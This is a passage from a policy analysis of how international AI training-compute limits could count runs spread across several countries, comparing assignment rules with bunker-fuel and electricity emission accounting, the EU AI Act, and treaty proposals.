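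The secretariat considered two rules for electricity traded between countries. Under the "generator option", the country that produces the electricity counts all the emissions, including those from exports. Under the "bilateral agreement option", the importing country adds the emissions from the electricity it buys, and the exporting country subtracts them. The secretariat saw no practical way for the importer to calculate these emissions alone, because only the exporter knows which power stations were running.

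German exports to the Netherlands show the difference. They came to 10.8 terawatt-hours in 1993. If all of it came from coal, at roughly 0.9 million tonnes of CO2 per terawatt-hour:

10.8 × 0.9 = 9.7 million tonnes

The generator option would leave these tonnes in the German total, and the bilateral option would move them to the Dutch one. But the two governments would first have to agree on the figure. If they used an assumed average of 0.6 for all German power stations, including nuclear ones, the result would be only 6.5 million tonnes. The secretariat noted that such an average can misstate the emissions from traded power, though the two countries' combined total stays correct if both use the same number. The governments would also have to decide how to count power lost in transmission and trades involving a third country.

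The generator option needed only fuel data that industrialised countries already collected, and it required no negotiation between buyer and seller. Its drawback was unfairness, because the consuming country did not have to account for the electricity it used, while the exporting country could find its own target harder to meet.

National inventories now assign emissions from electricity to the country that generates it. Under the IPCC manual, each country counts emissions within its borders, so the CO2 from a German coal plant enters the German total even if a Dutch factory uses the power or a foreign company owns the plant. This territorial rule already covered traded electricity, so, unlike bunker fuel, it did not become a memo item.

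Applied to computing, the generator rule would count the FLOP from the chips in Glomfjord toward Norway's total. A bilateral agreement would move that FLOP from Norway's total to the customer country's. Both points are inferences from the electricity rules, which were not written for computing.

The bilateral option would be easier for compute than for electricity in one respect. Electricity from different power stations mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace a Dutch factory's supply to a particular German plant. But a cloud company assigns specific chips to each customer and bills for the time, so it could report how much compute the customer used without choosing between averages.

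A cloud customer's country is harder to identify than the source of imported electricity, which arrives over a power line from a known neighbour. The customer can be on another continent and sign through a subsidiary. Norway would have to decide whether to make the agreement with Singapore, where Spring is based, or with China, where its reported parent is. It would also need to know who owned Spring, which the loan agreement did not disclose.

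## How would each assignment rule count a training run spread over several countries?

A location-based rule would have each country count the part of the training run it hosts. Other rules would assign the whole run to the developer's country, or divide it among the countries where the developer sells the model. The bunker options were designed for aviation and shipping fuel, so applying them to computing is an inference.

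### One run under seven rules

In this invented example, a developer in country D trains a model for 90 days on 6,400 Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents at three sites. Country A hosts 40% of the chips, B 35% and C 25%. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice:

6,400 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10^15 × 40% ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

A cloud company from country E runs the sites in A and B. It owns the chips in B and leases those in A from a finance firm in country F. A local company owns and runs the site in C. The developer later sells the model in ten countries, with equal sales in each. All these countries limit any single training run to 10^25 FLOP.

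The table gives FLOP in units of 10^24, so the whole run is 20 and the limit is 10. The proportional rule uses the estimate, cited by Richardson and colleagues, that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity.

| Compute rule | Closest bunker option | Whose total grows | Largest count (limit: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | National space | A (8), B (7), C (5) | 8 |
| Owner of the chips | Owner of the ship | F (8), E (7), C (5) | 8 |
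| Nationality of the cloud company | Country of the operator | E (15), C (5) | 15 |
| Nationality of the developer | Owner of the cargo | D (20) | 20 |
| Market where the model is sold | Destination of the cargo | Ten countries (2 each) | 2 |
| In proportion to computing capacity | In proportion to national emissions | Every country, including the United States (10.8) | 10.8 |
| Memo item | No assignment | Nobody's | None |

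The fuel-sale rule has no separate equivalent for compute. A ship can carry fuel away from the country that sold it, but nobody can store compute and use it elsewhere.

If each host state checks only its own share against the limit, none finds a breach, although the whole run is twice the limit. No state finds a breach under the ownership rule either. Under the cloud rule, E does find it, but only because one company happened to run two of the sites. The proportional rule puts the United States over the limit for a run in which it took no part.

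### Control and data

The host state has the strongest physical control, but officials in A could not tell from the site alone that its chips were doing 40% of a larger job. Having the building also does not guarantee control over what happens inside. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control of military AI, warns that critical actions may depend on a supplier's digital keys, its proprietary software or sites abroad.

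Data on where AI chips are is poor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July survey of proposed AI treaties, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. But the sites it had located housed only 15%.

That seems to favour the ownership rule, but Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. A host government can also demand declarations and check its own power and building records. It would need that information, because satellite images reliably show only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The site in A would use about 2.6 megawatts, and all three sites together would use less than 10.

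The chips' owner may have little to do with how they are used. The finance firm in F owns A's chips but does not decide what they compute. Aircraft leasing raised the same problem for the carrier rule in the 1990s.

A cloud company is better placed. It can secure the chips, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules, according to earlier research that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites. E's company would know that one customer was renting chips in both A and B but would know nothing about C.

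In most countries other than the United States, China and a handful in Europe, the cloud rule and the host-state rule would assign much of the compute to different governments. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a report on an Oxford study, counts only the United States, China and those European countries as having data centres that are on their own territory and run by domestic companies.

The developer coordinates the three sites, so it is the only party certain to know the size of the whole run. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on two language models, shows that a developer can add up the stages of training. Training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, counted by the EU's method.

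That calculation also shows how much depends on the developer's assumptions. If the developers had assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the result would have been divided by about 2.2. An understatement of that size would turn the 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example into about 9 × 10^24, just below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined three jurisdictions with compute thresholds and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

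### Coverage and avoidance

The host-state rule covers every chip except the few in orbit or on the high seas. The cloud rule needs an addition for developers that own their data centres; it could treat them as their own cloud companies. The developer rule fails if volunteers train a model without anyone in charge, although nobody has trained a frontier model that way. The market rule leaves out models that nobody sells, including any a developer keeps for its own research.

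Companies could also change the result under each rule by moving something. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that AI developers who find one country's safety rules too burdensome may move their work elsewhere, and compares them with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. The article gives no actual case, but the host-state rule would make this fairly easy, because a developer that rents chips can use ones in another country for its next run, provided there is spare capacity.

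Ownership is even easier to move. If the finance firm in F sold A's chips to a firm in another country and the lease continued, 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be counted in that country instead, while the training went on as before. Shipowners do much the same when they register a ship under a different flag. Under the cloud rule, the developer could rent from three companies of different nationalities, which would reduce the largest count from 15 × 10^24 FLOP back to 8 × 10^24.

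A developer can sign contracts through a foreign subsidiary, as ByteDance reportedly did in Singapore. Governments can counter this by looking at the ultimate parent company, as the new American export rule does. To get around that, the developer would have to move its headquarters, which is possible but much more disruptive than changing a contract.

Customers are the hardest to move, so large markets have considerable power over foreign developers. But dividing a run by sales produces ten counts of 2, and regulators can learn nothing about the model from those. A government that wants to use its market power has to count the whole run.

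The proportional rule is hard to avoid but gives governments little reason to restrain anyone. A country with 1% of the world's computing capacity could host the entire run and count only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A memo item would record the run without making any government responsible for it, as with bunker fuel.

### Why tonnes add up and limits per run do not

Suppose A, B and C agree to use no more than 10^27 FLOP a year for all AI training. They divide this budget into 5 × 10^26 for A, 3 × 10^26 for B and 2 × 10^26 for C. If each stays within its share, the total cannot exceed 10^27, and no government needs to know which runs the others are hosting. National limits on CO2 add up in the same way.

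A limit on single runs does not divide like this. If three countries each allow up to 10^25 FLOP, a developer that splits a run between them can reach:

3 × 10^25 = 30 × 10^24 FLOP

The governments could instead allow each country only a third of the limit, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A split run could then never exceed 10^25. But a developer could no longer do a run of 5 × 10^24 at a single site, although that is half the limit. No national figure solves both problems, because any figure high enough to permit every legal run at one site also permits an illegal run across several.

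The difference comes from what each limit is for. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whichever ship emitted it, so only the total matters. Twenty runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as the run in the example, but they produce twenty weaker models instead of one stronger one. To prevent the stronger model, governments have to add up all the compute used to train it before comparing the total with the limit.

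Companies could exploit thresholds in emissions rules in the same way. An airline that emitted 24,000 tonnes of CO2 a year could split into three companies that emitted 8,000 tonnes each. All three would fall below CORSIA's 10,000-tonne exemption threshold unless regulators treated them as one. But this would remove only a small part of the total emissions counted, whereas splitting a training run could completely defeat a per-run limit.

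### When two governments use different rules

If A counts the compute performed by chips on its territory and D counts its developers' runs wherever they take place, both count the 8 × 10^24 FLOP performed in A. Their totals for this run add up to 28 × 10^24 FLOP, although the run used only 20 × 10^24.

The overlap could be large worldwide. If the United States counted compute by the cloud company's nationality, its total would be roughly 76% of the world's capacity, based on the earlier estimate from Richardson and colleagues' data. If every other country counted by location, their totals would add another 46%, bringing the combined total to 122% of actual capacity.

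The opposite mismatch leaves compute uncounted. Suppose C counts only runs by its own developers, and D counts only compute on chips in its own territory. C leaves out the 5 × 10^24 FLOP because the developer is foreign, and D leaves them out because the chips are abroad. If A and B also followed C's rule, no country would count any of the run.

Under national budgets, double counting makes the combined limits tighter than governments intended, and a gap makes them looser. Under a limit per run, double counting does much less harm. If D sees the whole run and forbids it, A's partial count only adds some duplicate paperwork. But a gap can make the limit fail, because it may leave no government with the full figure.

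The concern in carbon pricing is the opposite, double charging, so the EU counts only half the emissions from each voyage to or from a foreign port. A compute regulator that counted half of every cross-border run would record this one as 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the limit and so not a breach.

### How the EU AI Act counts

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rule for adding up training compute, though it doesn't cap it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

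The EU AI Act combines three of the ideas in the table: the market determines whether the Act applies, the developer is normally responsible, and the count covers the whole model. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. If one of the ten markets in the example is in the EU, the developer must report 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the chips were in A, B and C.

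The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding but explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. They allow a developer to calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, as in the equation above. The formula does not include the chips' location. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

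The count includes both the main run and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). It also includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer discards. If a developer trains three models separately and averages their weights, it must add up the compute used for all three. Splitting a run between sites therefore doesn't reduce the count, even if the sites rarely exchange updates.

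Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with. Suppose a company in A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an unrelated company in B continues with 7 × 10^24, and a third in C adds 5 × 10^24. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company in B uses 7/8, so it becomes a provider. It must include the compute behind the weights it started from, so its total is 1.5 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold. The company in C uses 5/15, exactly a third, so it does not become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most modifications will stay below the one-third mark.

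A broader definition of the developer would catch some of these arrangements. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer and counts all the compute their project uses. If the companies in A, B and C had such an agreement, their count would be 2 × 10^25. But the paper would generally leave out compute used to build models that anyone can download for free. Companies without a formal agreement could therefore avoid a combined count by each publishing a partly trained model for the next one to continue training. The EU guidelines make no such exception for published weights.

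The EU's method is weaker on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in A and B to train a teacher, then 5 × 10^24 in C to train a student. Under the guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate its private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If generating the data took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the student would stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute too, and they noted that the Commission's earlier draft had done so.

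The teacher might fall under the Act even if the developer never sold it. The European Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others. It is unclear whether producing a student's training data qualifies. A developer can explicitly exclude the EU market. If another company then puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the provider's duties. But a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own research would probably fall outside the Act.

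For a cap, the count must come early enough to stop the run. The guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose notification when a developer commits its computing resources to the run. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, so a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

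In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, still gives the threshold as 10^25. Erben and colleagues have recommended 10^26, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At 10^26, the run in the example would be well below the threshold, wherever it took place.

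### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and don't specify a compute threshold. The other four, all from 2025, set thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

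The last two columns apply their thresholds to the invented run.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Whole run of 2 × 10^25 | If each host state checks only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Needs a licence | Needs no licence |
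| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Needs a licence | Needs no licence |

In three of the four cases, checking the shares separately gives the wrong result. Scher and colleagues' proposal catches the run only because its threshold is low. A developer could still evade separate national checks, but would have to divide the run among 20 countries instead of two.

Three of the proposals also regulate computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second and Aguirre above 10^18, while Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The smallest site in the example has 1,600 H100s and a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it exceeds all three thresholds. If governments applied these thresholds to each site, every host state would notice its part of the run. To avoid exceeding them, the developer would have to split the run across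 at least 7 sites for Aguirre's threshold, 64 for Miotti and colleagues' and 400 for Scher and colleagues'.

A host state can apply a speed threshold without help from other states, because it depends on the equipment at one site. The threshold doesn't show how much compute a run uses in total, but it gives officials a reason to ask if it is low enough to cover the site. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, roughly 40 times as many as the site in A has.

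### A rule for single runs and a rule for national budgets

For a limit per run, the developer's nationality is the best of the seven rules, provided that governments use the ultimate parent company's nationality. It assigns the whole run to one country, and the developer has the figures. Its main weakness is that the home government may have stayed out of the agreement or may want its own company to win. Flag states have a similar conflict of interest over strict rules for ships.

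As a second check, host states could, without waiting for D, let a developer use chips on their territory only if it declared the whole run, including the parts abroad. A would then count the FLOP in B and C solely to decide whether to allow the use of its own chips. The EU's court accepted comparable reasoning in 2011, when it let the EU count emissions over the Atlantic to calculate what an airline owed for using a European airport. That ruling concerned aircraft, so courts might not extend it to computing. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend could list the compute at each site. Somebody would still have to compare the declarations, which is one argument for an international body.

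A limit per run doesn't require any country to add the run's compute to its national total. The IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework would charge each ship for its fuel without assigning the emissions to any country. Governments could likewise record a run as a memo item and still forbid it for being too large, as long as one of them knew the run's total compute and had the power to enforce the limit.

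A national budget does need an assignment rule, and the host-state rule suits it best. Each FLOP run on land counts toward exactly one country's total, and that country's government can inspect the site and switch it off. The drawback is that a country that rents chips to foreigners uses up its own budget on their models, the same problem that arises when electricity is counted where it is generated. Countries that objected could agree to transfer compute between their totals. Developers could also move their runs to countries without a budget, and no assignment rule would prevent that unless it counted what the developer or cloud company ran abroad.

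Governments could use both kinds of limit at once. The run would take up 8 × 10^24 FLOP of A's budget, and regulators would compare the full 2 × 10^25 with the limit per run. Neither limit replaces the other, because a budget alone would let A use its entire 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one model. If there were only a limit per run, developers could carry out a thousand runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using nine times the three countries' combined yearly budget without breaking the rule.

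## Should an international body keep the account for cross-border compute?

An international body could add up the compute used in a training run that spans several countries, which no host state can do alone. The history of bunker fuel suggests giving it that job and few others. Governments would write the limit, the start date and the rule for deadlock into the treaty beforehand. Two detailed proposals, from 2023 and 2025, describe such a body, but neither fully settles who would report a run with chips in three countries.

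### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted agreed safety standards and could enforce them. They modelled it partly on ICAO's work on safety. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, and the American aviation regulator can then bar airlines based in a country that falls short. The IMO also audits its members, and foreign ports may detain ships from a country that fails.

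Trager and colleagues sketch standards under which a certified country would license AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. The country would also license companies that train at large scale, and data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report those that were training frontier models.

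Participating countries would enforce the certificates through trade by refusing products made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to obtain its own certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, but these bans would apply by default unless governments made the effort to exempt it.

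National regulators would keep the records, because training methods are valuable secrets that could leak through an international staff. A country without a capable regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

Suppose the invented run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by a developer in country D with chips in A, B and C, took place under these rules. The three sites have 2,560, 2,240 and 1,600 chips, so each would need a licence and would have to report its customer. The developer would have to describe the project, including its hardware, to a regulator before starting. If that regulator was D's, D would see the whole run. But the standards do not specify which country licenses a developer that trains abroad, or require A, B and C to compare their reports. Trager and colleagues expect the data centres' reports to help regulators notice when a developer splits its training between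 providers to evade the rules. Across borders, that would work only if the regulators exchanged the reports.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving an international authority much more power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers AI far beyond human ability a threat to human survival. Their fifteen-article draft treaty would create a technical body under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

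The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them. A government must report each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the technical body before it starts, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both approve the run in writing.

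Each government would also have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. It would update its register of these clusters every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and accept continuous checks on how the chips were used. Chip factories would be monitored too.

The duty to report covers runs by a government "or any entity within its jurisdiction". In the example, that most naturally means D must report the run, because the developer is based there. But the developer also rents chips at sites in A, B and C, and the article does not specify whether that brings it within those countries' jurisdiction. Inspectors must be present at "the training facility", in the singular, so it is unclear what happens when a run uses three.

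This matters less than it might, because the rest of the draft gives the technical body other ways to detect the run. The draft defines a training run as a computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and the definition does not divide that process at borders. Any government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, even if another government should have reported it first. The body would also check chip use at all three sites.

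The gap is widest if D stays outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would stop chip sales to non-members but let companies from those countries keep renting chips in member countries, under monitoring. D would then have no duty to report, and the draft does not name the host state that should report instead. The commentary does address a three-country case for banned research, in which a company in one country hires somebody in another to operate chips in a third. Each state must stop the part under its jurisdiction. A similar sentence naming the state that reports training would close most of the gap.

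### What a central account would add

The main argument for a central account is that one body would receive the figures from A, B and C, whose shares of 8, 7 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP are each below a limit of 10^25 but total 2 × 10^25. It could add them up before governments had agreed on an assignment rule, just as the IMO can limit the sulphur in a ship's fuel without assigning that sulphur to a country.

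A common account would also expose gaps between national rules. If C and D both leave out the 5 × 10^24 FLOP performed in C, neither government can tell from its own records that the other has left them out too, but a body with both sets of figures could.

An international body would also be more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared nuclear inspections to the inspection of a lift. A notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible as one from an outside inspector. Governments whose companies lead in AI are in much the same position as the owner. Small countries would save money too, since they could share one technical staff instead of each hiring its own.

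The objection about secrets is serious, but how serious depends on what the body collects. A list of developers, sites and FLOP would reveal much less than training code. Still, anyone who knows how much compute went into a model and how well it performs can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are, which a rival government would like to know.

### The warning from bunker fuel

The regulation of bunker fuel shows that a mandate can achieve little by itself. Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol set no numerical target, deadline or fallback. ICAO took almost nineteen years to agree on CORSIA, and the IMO has still not adopted its Net-Zero Framework. A treaty that only told governments to address cross-border training through a new AI agency could lead to similar delays.

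Delay would be more damaging for compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. An ordinary IMO amendment takes at least 22 months, with six for circulation and sixteen between adoption and entry into force. Over that time, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 7.5:

3^(22/12) ≈ 7.5

10^25 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

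By the time a limit of 10^25 FLOP came into force, developers would therefore be able to build the model it was meant to prevent with about an eighth as much compute. If methods improved faster, they would need even less.

Under the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could let a stricter limit expire by doing nothing. Amendments to the treaty would also need only the council's consent. That could make them much quicker than an IMO vote among more than a hundred parties, but it could also make them impossible if any council member objected.

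It would be hard to keep countries that benefit from delay out of the decisions. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization might reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the nuclear agency does for nuclear technology. Those countries have the most to lose from a cap, but a cap without them would cover little of the training it was meant to limit.

### A delegated rule that worked

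The IMO has often delayed, but on 1 January 2020 it cut the permitted sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.50% to 0.50% by mass. The new limit applied to ships of every size and flag, on domestic and international voyages. Some coastal areas already had a stricter limit of 0.10%. A ship could comply by burning lower-sulphur oil, switching to another fuel such as liquefied natural gas, or fitting a scrubber, which washes sulphur out of the exhaust.

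Flag states and port states enforce the sulphur limit. An inspector in Rotterdam cannot easily prove what a ship burned in the mid-Atlantic, so from March 2020 the IMO also prohibited ships without scrubbers from carrying non-compliant fuel for their own use. A sample from the tank is now enough to show a breach. Owners who cannot find compliant fuel must file a report, which the IMO says "is not an exemption", and the port state decides whether to accept it. Shipowners filed 55 such reports in 2020, when more than 60,000 ships were trading, according to the IMO's *Reduced limit on sulphur in marine fuel oil implemented smoothly through 2020* (2021).

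Early figures from ports suggested that most ships were complying with the sulphur limit. Singapore made 326 inspections in one quarter of early 2020 and found 12 ships without scrubbers slightly over the limit, probably because of residue in their tanks, gCaptain reported. The Swedish Club (2020), a marine insurer, counted only five sulphur-related detentions in the Asia-Pacific region for the part of the year it covered. It noted that the pandemic had kept inspectors off ships, so the low count may reflect fewer inspections more than compliant fuel. An IMO official said in March 2021 that non-compliance was very low, according to S&P Global (2021), but the IMO had an interest in a smooth start.

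Measurements at sea are better evidence because the crew does not choose when they happen. For *SO2 and NOx emissions from ships in North-East Atlantic waters*, Lee, Pasternak and colleagues (2025) flew a research aircraft through ships' exhaust plumes and calculated the fuel's sulphur content from the ratio of sulphur dioxide to CO2. In the open ocean, 8 of 19 ships were above the old limit in 2019, and 5 of 78 were above the new one, which was seven times stricter, in 2021 and 2022. Average sulphur content fell from 3.03% in 2019 to 0.31% in 2021. The sample is small and leaves out the largest ships, and elsewhere the paper reports 13 ships over the limit in 2021 alone. Even with 13 over the limit, most ships complied while far from any inspector.

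Ships still break the sulfur limit more often when they are farther from inspectors. *International maritime regulation decreases sulfur dioxide but increases nitrogen oxide emissions* (2023) reports that in the stricter European zones, 1.0% of ships measured at fixed stations, most of them near ports, were over the limit. The share was 5.3% among ships measured farther out by aircraft and drones, and about 30% at the zone's outer edge. The gap is partly due to method, since aircraft tend to pick out suspicious ships while fixed stations measure every ship that passes, but method alone probably doesn't explain such a steep increase.

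These results are mildly encouraging for compute. A data centre stays in one place, so the host state can send an inspector on any day of the year. The 2025 draft also contains a close equivalent of the ban on carrying dirty fuel. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would itself be a breach, so nobody would have to prove what the chips had computed.

### Why sulphur passed and carbon pricing stalled

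Both rules came before the same committee under the same treaty, so the IMO's procedure cannot explain the difference. Judging from how the rules work, the most likely explanations concern who benefits and who pays.

Sulphur harms people near the ship. A study that Finland submitted to the IMO in 2016 estimated that keeping the old sulphur limit would lead to more than 570,000 additional premature deaths between 2020 and 2025. Ships produce about 70% of their emissions within 400 km of a coast, so a coastal government that supported the new limit could expect cleaner air for its own citizens. By contrast, the benefit of a carbon price is spread over the whole world and mostly arrives later.

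The sulphur limit was also easier to comply with. Refineries could blend a suitable fuel from existing oil, and most ships switched to it. Oil producers could keep selling oil, whereas a carbon price is meant to make ships buy less of it. The sulphur limit raised no money, so governments had no fund to fight over. It also tightened an existing rule, under which the limit had already fallen from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012. The Net-Zero Framework would have created a new charge and a fund worth more than $10 billion a year.

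A training-compute cap works like the sulphur limit in that it sets one number for everybody, inspectors can check it at a fixed place, and it needs no fund. Politically it is closer to the carbon price, because a developer at the limit cannot switch to a cleaner substitute, as a shipowner can with low-sulphur fuel. Most of the burden would fall on the countries with the leading developers. They might accept it if they came to see large training runs as a danger to their own citizens, which is how Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to become possible.

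ICAO's history has a similar split. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. Better aircraft explain much of the improvement, but governments and airlines also both wanted fewer crashes. The certification proposal borrows from this safety work, but it would be a mistake to expect the same cooperation on a limit that members dislike.

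### A default that holds until the body acts

If members are likely to delay, a treaty can make delay less attractive, for instance with a provisional assignment, a rule that decides which country counts a run until the body agrees on something else. Neither proposal contains such a rule. The idea comes from the failure to assign bunker fuel emissions, which a temporary arrangement left out of every national total and which stayed out because negotiations deadlocked. A provisional assignment would have kept those emissions in national totals during the deadlock.

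The natural default for a compute budget is to count compute in the state that hosts the chips. A, B and C would count 8, 7 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the day the treaty took effect, and could negotiate about rented chips afterwards. Unlike the emergency thresholds in the 2025 draft, this default would not lapse if the council failed to agree.

However, a provisional rule gives the countries it favors a reason to keep it. D would obtain a large model without using any of its budget, so it would have a strong reason to block a permanent rule that counted the run against the customer's country. A stricter default could count the run once against the host states and again against D until they settled the matter. The run would then use up 4 × 10^25 FLOP of national budgets instead of 2 × 10^25, which would give both sides a reason to negotiate, but the double counting would also penalize countries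 that were negotiating in good faith.

A harder problem is that governments must agree on the default before they sign. Had the Kyoto Protocol provisionally assigned shipping emissions to the country of fuel sale, the Dutch total would have risen by about a fifth, and the Netherlands might have refused to join. Negotiators left the emissions out in 1997 to secure an agreement. Agreeing on a default would be easier for compute, because every data centre on land already has a host state and no government would have to accept responsibility for activity on the high seas.

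### A common reserve inside the cap

Even a good default rule would leave some compute unassigned. A satellite has no host state, and two governments may disagree about a data embassy. A treaty could set aside part of the total as a common reserve and count unassigned runs against it. The reserve would work like a memo item, except that it would fall under the cap.

A, B and C divide the earlier budget of 10^27 FLOP a year in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. They put a tenth of it, 10^26, into the reserve, so their own budgets shrink to 4.5, 2.7 and 1.8 × 10^26. If they cannot agree who should count the run in the example, it uses a fifth of the reserve. After five such runs the reserve is empty, and no further run may start until some country agrees to count it. This keeps the total within 10^27, however long the dispute lasts.

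The drawback is that compute would sit idle in a year with few disputes. Governments could return what was left of the reserve at the end of the year, in the same ratio, but this would create a new incentive, because each country would in effect lose its share of what unassigned runs had used. The table shows how much each country would lose to the run, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Country | Host states count the run | Reserve charged at the run's actual size | Reserve charged at 1.5 times the run's size |
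|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 |

If the run's actual size is deducted from the reserve, B and C do better when nobody claims the run, because A contributes half of the reserve. They would then have a reason to keep the dispute going. Deducting one and a half times the run's size makes every country worse off than if it had counted its own part. The multiplier would have to be high enough to do this even for the least affected country, and it would make the cap tighter than governments had intended.

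Even a well-designed reserve would need somebody to refuse the sixth run. The body could announce that the reserve was empty, but only a government with power over the chips could switch them off. For chips on a satellite, that government would be the state of registry, which might itself want the run. Developers might also hurry to start disputed runs in January, before others had used up the reserve.

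A reserve protects only a yearly budget, and a limit per run would still need a complete count of each run.

### One report for the whole run

A duty on the developer could provide that count. Before training, the developer would send the body a single report with the planned total and every site, and receive a registration number. Data centres in member countries would refuse large jobs without one. When the run ended, each site would report the compute it had supplied, and the body would compare the sum with the developer's figure:

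8 + 7 + 5 = 20 (in units of 10^24 FLOP)

This would be a modest change to either proposal. Under Trager and colleagues' standards, the developer already reports to a national regulator, which could forward the totals and keep the technical details. Under the 2025 draft, governments report, and naming the developer would determine which government had to pass the report on. The paperwork would cost very little compared with the training run. The bigger drawback is that one office would hold a list of the world's largest training projects, which would be a target for spies.

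This would make an honest developer easy to supervise, but a dishonest one could register three supposedly unrelated runs of 8, 7 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, under three company names, and combine the results. The sites' figures would match all three reports, so the body would have to examine the traffic between the sites or the training code to detect the split. The 2025 draft requires governments to hand over the code for this sort of reason. Whatever form the reports take, there is therefore a trade-off between protecting the developer's secrets and catching deliberate splitting.

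If only data centres with more than 1,000 chips had to report, the developer could also avoid reporting by spreading its 6,400 chips over seven sites. The threshold would therefore have to be much lower, as it is in the 2025 draft.

### No chips for uncertified countries

None of this binds a country that stays outside, so both proposals would withhold chips from such countries. A government that stayed out of a bunker-fuel agreement lost nothing, and its ships could even gain customers, whereas one that stayed out of a compute agreement would be unable to replace the ageing chips in its data centres.

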